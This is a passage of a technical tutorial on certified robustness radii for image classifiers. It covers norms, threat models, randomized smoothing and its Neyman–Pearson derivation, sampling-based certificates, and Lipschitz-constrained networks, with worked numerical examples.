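# Certified robustness radii for classifiers, and when certified balls contain adversarial examples

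## What does a certified radius promise?

A certified radius is a distance around one input to a classifier. The classifier is proven to give every point closer than that distance the same answer it gives the input. Researchers began to compute these radii because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a person still sees what was there before but the classifier gets it wrong.

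A classifier takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel intensities, and returns one class from a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are mostly neural networks, which compute a score for every class and return the highest-scoring one. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues showed that small, well-chosen changes to an input could change the class that a classifier returns. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably stable networks, trace the field to those two papers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report that they made Inception v3, a large image classifier, mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

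Most of the defences that followed failed. One of them, defensive distillation, retrained a network on its own softened outputs and cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images. Random testing can't establish that a classifier is robust either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker searches deliberately and may find failures that random trials miss, which is why a proof that covers every small change at once is appealing.

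### What the attacker may change

Such a proof needs a definition of "small". Researchers define it in a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The capabilities matter most for certified radii. Researchers specify them with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a budget ε, the largest size allowed. The attacker's knowledge doesn't matter, because the proof covers every point within the budget, including any that an attacker with full access to the network would pick.

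Three norms dominate the work on images. The ℓ0 distance counts the pixels that differ, however much each one differs. (Strictly it is no norm, since doubling a change does not double it, but the field calls it one.) The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance: square every change, add them up, take the square root. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Take an image of four grey pixels, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let an attacker add the perturbation e = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Then:

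- ℓ0 size: 2, because two pixels change
- ℓ2 size: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5
- ℓ∞ size: 0.4

On larger images, two changes can have the same size by one measure and very different sizes by another. Turning one pixel from black to white has ℓ2 size 1, and so does changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, but their ℓ0 sizes are 1 and 10,000 and their ℓ∞ sizes are 1 and 0.01. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 to one pixel, 25 to each of a hundred pixels, or 8 to each of a thousand.

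Different norms suit different attackers. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, point out that many of the best-known physical attacks, such as graffiti-like marks on road signs or eyeglasses that fool face recognition, fit ℓ0 better than ℓ2 because they change a limited area by any amount. Carlini and colleagues call all norm-based threat models "highly limited" as descriptions of real attackers. They still defend these models because they make robustness a well-defined quantity, and because a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

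Given a threat model, an adversarial example is an input that is within the budget of some clean input and has the same true label, but that the classifier gets wrong. The true label is the one that a competent human, or the definition of the task, would give. Many papers also require the classifier to be right about the clean input, and some count any input that the classifier labels differently from the clean one, regardless of the true labels. The usual definition also assumes that changes within the budget preserve the true label, which the norm does not guarantee.

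### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate is a proof that a specified classifier's prediction is constant over a specified region. A complete statement of it has four parts, and omitting any of them changes the meaning.

There is a classifier. This sounds too obvious to mention, but under randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among a network's answers to noisy copies of the input, the proof covers the vote (the smoothed classifier) and not the network underneath (the base classifier). There is a centre, the input at the middle of the region; a radius for one photograph carries no information about the next. There is a norm together with a radius R, which fix the certified ball. And there is a property, which is that the prediction stays the same. In symbols, with f the classifier and x the centre:

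‖x′ − x‖ < R implies f(x′) = f(x)

The definition does not use the true label. Brau and colleagues therefore say that it makes a prediction "stable", not "correct". If a model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at prediction time, and they see no current method that comes close to this.

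Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, say certification aims to guarantee that the ball contains no adversarial examples. That guarantee follows only if the classifier is also right at the centre. In that case, it is right at every x′ in the ball that has the same true label as the centre.

Some papers take correctness into account when defining the radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) defines the robustness radius as the distance to the nearest wrong answer, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong has radius zero. Under Brau and colleagues' definition, the same input can have a large radius. Papers usually avoid this ambiguity by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which it also has a certified radius of at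 least a stated size. A radius quoted alone still needs checking. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) lists users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness among the security risks of certification.

### A radius that anyone can check

For a linear classifier with two classes, the whole argument fits in a few lines. The classifier computes the score w·x + b and returns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary is the line (in higher dimensions, the hyperplane) on which the score is zero, and the certified radius in ℓ2 is the distance to it:

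R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2). The score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, and R = 12/5 = 2.4.

A perturbation e shorter than 2.4 can't change the answer. Adding e to x changes the score to 12 + w·e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·e is at least −‖w‖₂‖e‖₂, which here is −5‖e‖₂. So the new score is at least 12 − 5‖e‖₂, which is positive whenever ‖e‖₂ < 2.4.

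No one could prove a larger radius. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite w, and *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary as −(w·x + b)w/‖w‖₂². In the example, this is −(12/25)(3, 4) = (−1.44, −1.92), which leads to the point (1.56, 0.08), where the score is exactly zero. Moving slightly further in the same direction, to a distance of 2.41, leads to (1.554, 0.072), where the score is −0.05 and the classifier returns the other class.

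The radius of 2.4 applies only to ℓ2. For ℓ∞, the formula in *DeepFool* divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, giving a radius of 12/7, or about 1.71. An attacker with an ℓ0 budget of one coordinate can set that coordinate to any value. Changing (3, 2) to (3, −2) lowers the score to 9 − 8 − 5 = −4, which changes the predicted class. The ℓ2 certificate remains true because this change has ℓ2 length 4 and falls outside the certified ball, but it doesn't protect against this attacker.

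### Soundness and completeness

A neural network's decision boundary is far more complicated than a line, and computing the exact distance to it is usually infeasible. Methods therefore certify a radius that may be smaller than the exact distance. Two terms describe how the certified radius may and may not differ from that distance.

A method is sound if it never certifies a ball in which the prediction changes. In the linear example, a method that returned 1.5 would be sound but would understate the radius, while one that returned 2.5 would be unsound. The point (1.554, 0.072) would be a counterexample, because it lies inside the larger ball and the prediction there differs from the one claimed.

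Completeness is a property of verifiers, which are programs that take a classifier, a centre and a radius and try to establish whether the ball is safe. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the ball safe or returns a counterexample. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Sidibomma, 2026) describes this as always reaching a definite yes or no. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove that a safe ball is safe. Jin and colleagues also call a radius complete if any larger one would include a point where the prediction changes, as with the 2.4 above.

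Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that declined every request would be sound. The difficulty is certifying large balls without error. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), reports that complete verification of ordinary networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. It also reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify. Most practical methods for large networks are therefore sound but incomplete.

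Two weaker guarantees can be mistaken for soundness. Probabilistic methods, such as randomized smoothing, may certify an unsafe ball with some small probability, say 0.1%. This probability comes from the method's own random draws and applies separately to each input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes "proxy certificates", which take less compute and limit false approvals to a fraction α on average across the population of inputs. That limit is not guaranteed for any particular input or class, so it does not prove that any single ball is safe.

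Published certificates can also be simply unsound. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a published formula that derives a radius from the flatness of a network's loss, the number that measures how badly a prediction misses. The formula gave a radius of 0.0299, within which the loss should rise by no more than 0.0001. A perturbation of size 0.01 raised it by 0.00232. This certificate promised a limit on the loss rather than a constant class, but a single point inside the ball that breaks the promise refutes either kind.

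### Proofs from below, attacks from above

Let d be the distance from the centre to the nearest point where the prediction changes. A sound certificate of radius R shows that d is at least R. A successful attack of size s shows that d is at most s, because it finds a change of prediction at that distance. Together they give R ≤ d ≤ s, so larger certified radii and smaller successful attacks both narrow the range of possible values for d.

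A ball that a verifier fails to certify may still be safe. An attack may also find no adversarial examples in a ball because the attack is weak, as happened with defensive distillation. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) mentions the CLEVER score, a quick estimate of the distance d to the boundary, and notes that it is not a certificate. The score may be larger or smaller than d.

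The gap between R and s can be wide. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares the two on 100 inputs from a rotated handwritten digit task, where the certified property is that a numerical output stays within a tolerance. The attack reached the edge of its search range on 18 inputs. On the other 82, the attack radius was on average 3.4 times the certified one. We can't tell from the ratio how much of that gap is due to a loose proof and how much to a weak attack. The paper counts 98 of the 100 certificates as "empirically sound", which means only that one attack didn't break them. On the remaining two, the attack radius was smaller than the certified radius, which is impossible if the certificate is sound.

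### Three balls

Discussions of defences involve three different balls, and it is easy to carry a guarantee from one over to another.

| Ball | Centre | Radius | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ball | The clean input | ε, an assumption of the threat model | Every input the attacker may submit |
| Certified ball | The input for which the certificate holds | R, proven for a classifier | Only inputs with the same prediction as the centre |
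| Recovery ball | The clean, compressed input | δ, proven for a recovery map | The recovered input |

The budget ball describes which perturbations the attacker can make and does not depend on the classifier. If it lies inside a certified ball around the same clean input, the attacker cannot change the prediction. In deployment, only the possibly perturbed input is available. If the certified radius at that input exceeds the attacker's budget ε in the same norm, the clean input lies inside the certified ball and would have received the same prediction.

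The recovery ball comes from defences that repair an input before classifying it. A recovery map estimates the clean input from the attacked one, with a proven bound on the error. In Bafna and colleagues' version, the attacker may overwrite a fixed number of pixels, and the map estimates a compressed copy of the clean image that keeps only its largest frequency components. The attacker's budget is therefore measured in ℓ0, while the recovery bound δ is an ℓ2 distance from the compressed copy.

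That bound does not depend on the classifier. It limits only where the recovered input lies, so the prediction may change anywhere in that region, whereas a sound certificate rules out every prediction change in its ball. Suppose the linear classifier above receives its inputs from a recovery map, with (3, 2) as the clean, compressed input. If δ = 2, every possible recovered input lies within the certified radius of 2.4 and gets the same prediction. If δ = 3, the recovered input could be (1.2, −0.4), where the score is −3 and the prediction flips. Neither δ nor the certified radius R determines whether an attacker could make the recovery map output that point. For a neural network, R is usually only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest prediction change, so such a point may not exist even when δ exceeds R. Bafna and colleagues hoped δ would be small enough that the ball contained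 no adversarial examples, but conceded that some might remain in practice.

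## How does random noise give a certified radius?

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by taking a vote among a network's predictions on noisy copies of it. A small change to the input can shift the vote only a little, so a class that wins by a wide margin must also win at every input within a provable radius. Cohen and colleagues proved the version of this guarantee that most later work uses. Two earlier groups had proved looser versions, which give smaller radii for the same votes.

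The network underneath is the base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often under noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every pixel gets its own independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The value of σ is the same for all inputs. Let pA be the probability of the most frequent class at x and pB that of the runner-up. Then g's prediction is constant within the ℓ2 distance

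R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53. The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence known to work on full-resolution ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes.

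### Deriving the radius

Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + e. The noisy copies of x follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x, and those of x + e follow the same distribution shifted by e. We want to find the smallest share of the second distribution on which f could return class A, given only that f returns A on at least a share pA of the first.

That depends on which points f assigns to A. Every possible noisy image z has a density under each distribution, and dividing the second density by the first gives

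ratio(z) = exp( e·(z − x)/σ² − ‖e‖²/(2σ²) )

Points with a low ratio are more common among the copies of x than among the copies of x + e. The worst base classifier therefore returns A on the points with the lowest ratios, until those points make up a fraction pA of the copies of x, and returns another class everywhere else.

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, and its proof is an exchange argument. Let S be the set of points with a ratio of at most t, with t chosen so that S has exactly pA of the probability around x. Any other region with at least that share must replace any part of S it omits with points outside S that have at least as much probability around x. For each unit of probability around x, the omitted points have at most t units around x + e and the replacements have more than t, so the exchange can't lower A's share around x + e.

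For two Gaussians of equal width, the ratio depends on z only through e·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. S is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to e. In that one direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the boundary of a half-space with share pA lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the centre towards the boundary by ‖e‖ reduces A's share to

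Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖e‖/σ)

The same argument applies to the runner-up. Its worst case is a half-space at the far end of the same direction, and its share grows to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖e‖/σ). Class A still wins if its smallest possible share exceeds the runner-up's largest possible share. Because Φ is increasing, we can compare the arguments directly:

Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖e‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖e‖/σ

Solving for ‖e‖ gives ‖e‖ < R. This condition doesn't depend on the direction of e, so the certified region is a ball. If we don't know how the remaining votes are split among the other classes, we can take pB = 1 − pA, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

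We can check the formula on the linear classifier from the previous section, where the input (3, 2) lies 2.4 from the boundary. With σ = 1, a noisy copy of the input stays on the same side with probability Φ(2.4) = 0.9918, so the formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.9918) = 2.4, the exact distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary for every two-class linear classifier.

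The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are below 2. But that length is spread over 150,528 numbers, and the proof uses only the component along e, which has a standard deviation of 0.5.

### Why no larger ball follows from the same votes

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight. For any perturbation e longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly the probabilities pA and pB at x whose smoothed version returns a different class at x + e. This base classifier returns A on the first half-space from the derivation, the runner-up on the second, and any other class in between. So no one can certify a larger region containing this ball from the two probabilities alone.

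A particular smoothed classifier may still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case with inputs on a line. Let σ = 1, and let f return "cat" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "dog" everywhere else. At 0, 54% of the noisy copies fall outside the interval, so the vote is "dog". Even fewer copies land inside the interval when the input is anywhere else, so g returns "dog" everywhere and its true radius is infinite. The formula certifies a radius of only Φ⁻¹(0.54), or about 0.1, at 0.

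Further information about f can give a larger certified radius. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) uses certificates at neighbouring inputs. If a neighbour's certified ball encloses the one around x, the distance from x to the edge of the larger ball is also a valid radius for x. The paper reports larger radii for more than 80% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with an average gain of about 5%.

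Some of that gain may be sampling error. The derivation above implies that R can differ between two inputs by at most the distance between them. So with exact probabilities, a single enclosing ball can't give a larger certified radius around x than the original ball did. Real gains could come from joining several balls or from the limited range of pixel values, and the paper uses both.

### From votes to a certificate

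For a neural network, nobody can compute pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies of x (they use 100) and take the most frequent class as a guess at A.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies (they use 100,000) and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA from the count.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

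Step 2 needs fresh copies because a class picked for having the most votes in a sample tends to be over-represented in that sample. If the guess in step 1 is wrong, the bound will usually be below 1/2 and the procedure will abstain.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. Given k votes out of n, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of getting k or more votes is exactly α. If the true pA were lower, a count that high would be even less likely. The bound therefore exceeds the true pA with probability at most α, and when it doesn't, the theorem applies.

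When all n votes agree, the condition is pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.91. Less one-sided votes give much less:

| Share of votes for the top class | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 0.989 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 0.796 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.595 | 0.12 |
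| 50% | below 0.5 | none (abstains) |

The radii for 99%, 80% and 60% are half those listed for σ = 1 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). Losing one vote in a hundred reduces the radius by 40%, because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1.

A unanimous vote gives the largest radius that can be certified with a given number of samples, and more sampling raises this limit slowly. Ten times as many votes would raise it from 1.91 to 2.17, and a radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million unanimous votes. The limit is visible in the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, where certified accuracy with σ = 0.5 is 37% at radius 1.0, 29% at 1.5, and zero at 2.0. With σ = 1, it is still 19% at radius 2.0, but the stronger noise destroys more of the image, and accuracy without any attack drops from 57% to 44%.

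Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Later systems often put a denoiser in front of the network instead. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Their companion procedure, PREDICT, which returns a class without a radius, took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies and abstained on 12% of the images because the top two classes were too close.

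An attacker can also try to make PREDICT abstain. A perturbation slightly shorter than R may leave class A with barely more than half of the votes. The smoothed classifier's prediction is still A, but PREDICT will often abstain.

### What α means for a whole test set

The failure probability α applies to one run of CERTIFY on one input. On 10,000 test images, α = 0.001 allows up to 10 false certificates on average. The real number is probably lower, since a false certificate requires both an unlucky sample and a change of prediction inside the claimed ball.

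Someone who needs all 10,000 certificates to hold at once can run each at α = 10⁻⁷. The probability that at least one fails is then at most 0.001, and the ceiling on the radius for σ = 0.5 falls only from 1.91 to 1.80.

Certified accuracy needs a correction too, because the reported share may include some false certificates. Cohen and colleagues prove a lower limit for it. If CERTIFY returns the right class and a radius above r on Y of m images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy at r is at least

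(1/(1 − α)) × (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m))

Their best-known result is 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on 500 ImageNet images. With α and ρ both at 0.001, the formula gives at least 48%. That figure applies only to those 500 images, and how well they represent other photographs is a separate statistical question.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody chooses a run based on its result. Running CERTIFY 20 times on one image and keeping the largest radius can raise the failure probability to almost 2%. A search through many neighbouring inputs for the largest enclosing ball has the same problem unless it divides α among its attempts.

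### The base classifier can fail inside the ball

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g, so the base classifier f can still have adversarial examples inside the certified ball. For example, we can take the linear classifier again with σ = 1 and change its answer inside a disc of radius 0.1 around (3.5, 2). Only 0.44% of the noisy copies of (3, 2) land in the disc, so pA drops from 0.9918 to 0.9874 and the certified radius from 2.4 to 2.24. If the original answer was right at (3, 2) and throughout the disc, f now has adversarial examples just over 0.4 away from (3, 2), well inside the certified ball. The smoothed classifier still gets them all right, because few of their noisy copies land in the disc either.

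The separation is more extreme with images. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs, has 3,072 numbers per image, and noise with σ = 0.5 puts nearly all copies at a distance of about 28 from the original. Practically none of them land in a certified ball of radius 1.9, so the base classifier could be wrong at every point in that ball without measurably changing the vote.

If a developer certifies with the vote but answers users with a single pass through f to save time, those answers have no certificate. Even when the vote is used, floating-point rounding can break the guarantee, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic.

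### Noise chosen separately for each input

Using one σ for all inputs is a compromise. An input near a decision boundary needs little noise, or the vote will go to the wrong class, while an input far from any boundary could have a larger radius with a larger σ. Several papers therefore chose, for each input, the σ that gives the largest radius.

The simple certificate fails when σ is chosen separately for each input. Its proof compares votes at x and x + e under noise of the same width, but the system may use a different width at x + e. The radius computed at x therefore applies to a classifier that uses the σ chosen for x on every input, not to the system under attack, whose σ varies.

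Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, applied the Neyman–Pearson argument to noise whose width differs between x and x + e. The density ratio then also depends on the distance of z from a centre. The worst-case region for the other class is a ball if the noise is narrower at x + e than at x, and everything outside a ball if it is wider.

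In high dimension, even a small change in σ can invalidate the certificate. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7 and rarely differs from that by more than 1. At σ = 0.4765, the typical length is 26.4. The two sets of noisy copies therefore lie on almost separate shells, and a base classifier could return A on one shell and another class on the other. The vote could then change even if the attacker hardly moved the input.

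Súkeník and colleagues calculate that, for a CIFAR-10 image with pA = 0.999, no certificate is possible between two points if σ at the attacked point is less than 0.953 times σ at the centre. For ImageNet, the threshold is 0.994. These thresholds apply at zero distance, so the two values of σ must be even closer for a useful radius. *SmoothMix* (2021) proves a similar result for a wider family of noise distributions and concludes that σ must be almost constant across the region to be certified.

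Sun and colleagues satisfy that condition by certifying the choice of σ as well. Their system has two stages. A first network chooses σ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. This network is smoothed too, with a fixed noise level, so CERTIFY can return a radius Rσ within which its choice stays the same. A second smoothed classifier then uses the chosen σ and gets its own radius Rc in the usual way. The final radius is

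R = min(Rσ, Rc)

Every input within Rσ gets the same σ, so the whole system behaves there like a classifier with fixed σ, and the original theorem applies up to Rc. Outside that ball, the choice of σ may vary in any way. The failure probabilities of the two stages add up, so the system gives each stage α/2. With σ = 1 and 99% of the votes, this reduces the radius only from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

The two-stage system's practical advantage is a wider range of radii. On CIFAR-10, with a diffusion denoiser in front of the classifier and 10,000 samples, the fine-tuned two-stage system reaches 45.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method with adaptive noise. A plain smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 reaches 49.5% at that radius, so the two-stage system isn't the best choice when only one moderate radius matters. But the plain classifier certifies nothing at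 radius 1.75 or above, while the two-stage system still has 8.8% certified accuracy at 1.75. Certification with the two-stage system takes about 60% longer than with fixed noise.

### Predicting the radius with a second network

Running the network thousands of times per input is too slow for many uses. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces those runs with a single run of a surrogate network. The method runs the ordinary sampling once for each training image and trains the surrogate to predict the resulting vote shares from the clean image.

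The surrogate network's top probability qA may exceed pA, so a calibration step corrects it. For each of M separate inputs, sampling gives a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the share of noisy copies that f puts in the surrogate's predicted class. Subtracting each bound from the corresponding qA gives M differences. The correction τ is the difference in position ⌈(M + 1)(1 − γ)⌉ when they are sorted in increasing order, so roughly a share γ of them are larger. At deployment the radius is σΦ⁻¹(qA − τ), which requires no sampling. If each Clopper–Pearson bound fails with probability β, then for a new random input, with probability at least 1 − β − γ, qA − τ is a true lower bound on the vote share of the surrogate's predicted class, and therefore also on pA. When that bound is true and exceeds 1/2, the predicted class has more than half of the votes, so the surrogate's answer equals g's answer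 at the input and g is constant on the ball.

On CIFAR-10, RRISE gave the right class with a positive radius on 70.3% of the test images, against 70.9% for ordinary sampling with 10,000 copies. After about 50,000 queries the savings covered the cost of training. Both figures, however, use a total failure level of 0.25, which is 250 times the usual α of 0.001. (Park and colleagues also computed τ on a tenth of the test set and then reported results on all of it.)

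At that level, the guarantee allows false lower bounds on up to a quarter of inputs. The share can be higher among inputs that receive a positive radius. If only 40% of inputs received one, all the false bounds could be among them, and five in eight of those certificates would be invalid. An invalid certificate leaves the stated radius unproven, but the ball may still contain no counterexample, since g may be more robust than the formula can prove.

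The probability also has a different meaning from CERTIFY's α. CERTIFY draws fresh noise each time it runs, so any fixed input has at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Once RRISE has its surrogate and its τ, its radii are deterministic, so an input with a false radius gets the same false radius every time. The guarantee limits only how common such inputs are on average, and it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Park and colleagues warn about shifts in that distribution, and an attacker who chooses what to submit causes a severe one.

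Another problem is that the certificate covers g, but users get the surrogate's answers. At another point x′ in the certified ball, g gives the same class, but the surrogate may not. So the surrogate can have adversarial examples inside a ball that RRISE has validly certified for g.

### The limits in high dimension

The formula for R does not contain the number of input dimensions d, but d comes back as soon as the threat model uses a norm such as ℓ∞. For p of 2 or more, a perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most d^(1/2 − 1/p) times its ℓp length. An ℓ2 radius R therefore guarantees an ℓp radius of

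Rp = R / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

For ℓ∞, the divisor is √d. The largest radius in the table above, 1.91, becomes 0.034 on CIFAR-10, or about 9 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. On a 224 by 224 colour image, it becomes 0.0049, or just over one step.

Changing the noise doesn't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) tested generalized Gaussian noise, whose shape can be matched to the norm, and for p above 2 found at best a constant-factor improvement over plain Gaussian noise with the conversion above. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, credit that paper with a proof that, for certain classes of noise, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at the rate 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). Later papers extended the result to more distributions.

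Cohen and colleagues point out that images with more pixels tolerate more noise. Going from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels replaces each pixel with 16, and averaging 16 noisy pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. So σ and the ℓ2 radius can be about four times as large for the same visible content. The ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, which also grows by a factor of four, so by this estimate the higher resolution leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged.

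Ettedgui and colleagues argue that the limits come from the certificates, not from smoothing itself. A standard certificate uses only the vote under one noise distribution. This doesn't reveal how the decision boundary curves, so the certificate must hold for the worst boundary consistent with that vote. For uniform noise and sharply curved boundaries, they prove that the gap between the certificate's bound and the smoothed classifier's true worst case approaches its largest possible value as the dimension d grows. In trained CIFAR-10 models, they found signs that the standard certificate underestimated robustness on nearly half of the correctly classified images.

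Their remedy is to probe f with several kinds of noise during certification while leaving the smoothed classifier unchanged. With enough kinds, the certificate comes arbitrarily close to the true worst case. But in their general proof, the number of noise distributions grows exponentially with d.

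## How can a radius be proved without randomness?

A smoothed classifier's certificate depends on random votes, so it has a small probability of being false. Deterministic methods instead calculate a radius from the network's weights. In exact arithmetic they have no failure probability, and their certificates apply to the network itself rather than to a vote among its answers. These methods differ in how much computation they need and in what we can conclude about a ball they fail to certify.

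### Limiting how fast the scores change

The cheapest method needs only one number about the network. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. Let F(x) be the list of class scores that the network computes for x. Then, for every perturbation e,

‖F(x + e) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖e‖₂

Let A be the highest-scoring class and let the margin M be A's score minus the runner-up's. An attacker who wants to change the prediction must close the gap between A and some other class B, which is at least M. Write v for the change in the scores. The gap changes by v_A − v_B, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can shrink by at most √2‖v‖₂, because the vector with 1 for A and −1 for B has length √2. Since ‖v‖₂ is at most L‖e‖₂, class A stays ahead whenever √2·L‖e‖₂ < M. The certified radius is therefore

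R = M / (√2·L)

If L = 1 and the scores are 3.1, 1.7 and 0.2, the margin is 1.4 and R = 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.99. This calculation takes one pass through the network, whereas smoothing takes thousands.

We can test the formula on the linear classifier from the first section, which has a score of 12 at (3, 2), weights of length 5 and an exact radius of 2.4. Suppose we give one class half of the score and the other class minus half, so that their scores at this point are 6 and −6. Then L = 5/√2, and the formula gives the exact radius, 12/5 = 2.4. If we instead give one class the full score and the other 0, the margin is still 12 but L is 5, and the formula gives only 1.70. Both versions classify every point the same way, so a Lipschitz certificate can be too small merely because of how the network assigns scores to the classes.

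Smoothing is related to this method. Brau and colleagues point out that, for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share is a (1/σ)-Lipschitz function of the input, and that applying the margin argument to it gives the radius from the previous section.

### Building networks with a small L

We don't know the Lipschitz constant L of an ordinarily trained network, but we can get an upper bound by multiplying the constants of its layers. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The constant for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is 1.

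The product can be far larger than L. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged and L = 1. Ten such pairs also leave every input unchanged, but the product is now about a million, so the certified radius is about a millionth of what L = 1 would give.

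Designers avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Every orthogonal layer has constant 1, and so does any stack of them. Brau and colleagues sort the ways of keeping weights orthogonal by where the constraint enters:

- **In the loss.** Training adds a penalty for the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix. The weights end up only close to orthogonal, so the limit on L isn't strict.
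- **In the layer.** Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. (For a 2 by 2 matrix it is a rotation.)
- **In the optimizer.** The weights start out orthogonal, and every training step is a small rotation that keeps them so.

A small L doesn't guarantee a large radius, because dividing all the scores by 100 divides both L and the margin by 100 and leaves the radius unchanged. Training must also enlarge the margin relative to L, for example with a loss that penalizes inputs where the correct class's margin is below √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius the designer wants to certify.

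A large margin is evidence of robustness only if we know how fast the margin can fall. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. The first, a standard ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its L must be over 100. The second has L = 1 and a certified radius of about 0.24, which implies a margin of only about 0.34.

Transformers with standard attention have no finite L, because attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, which lets the output change arbitrarily fast. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

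### How much accuracy these networks certify

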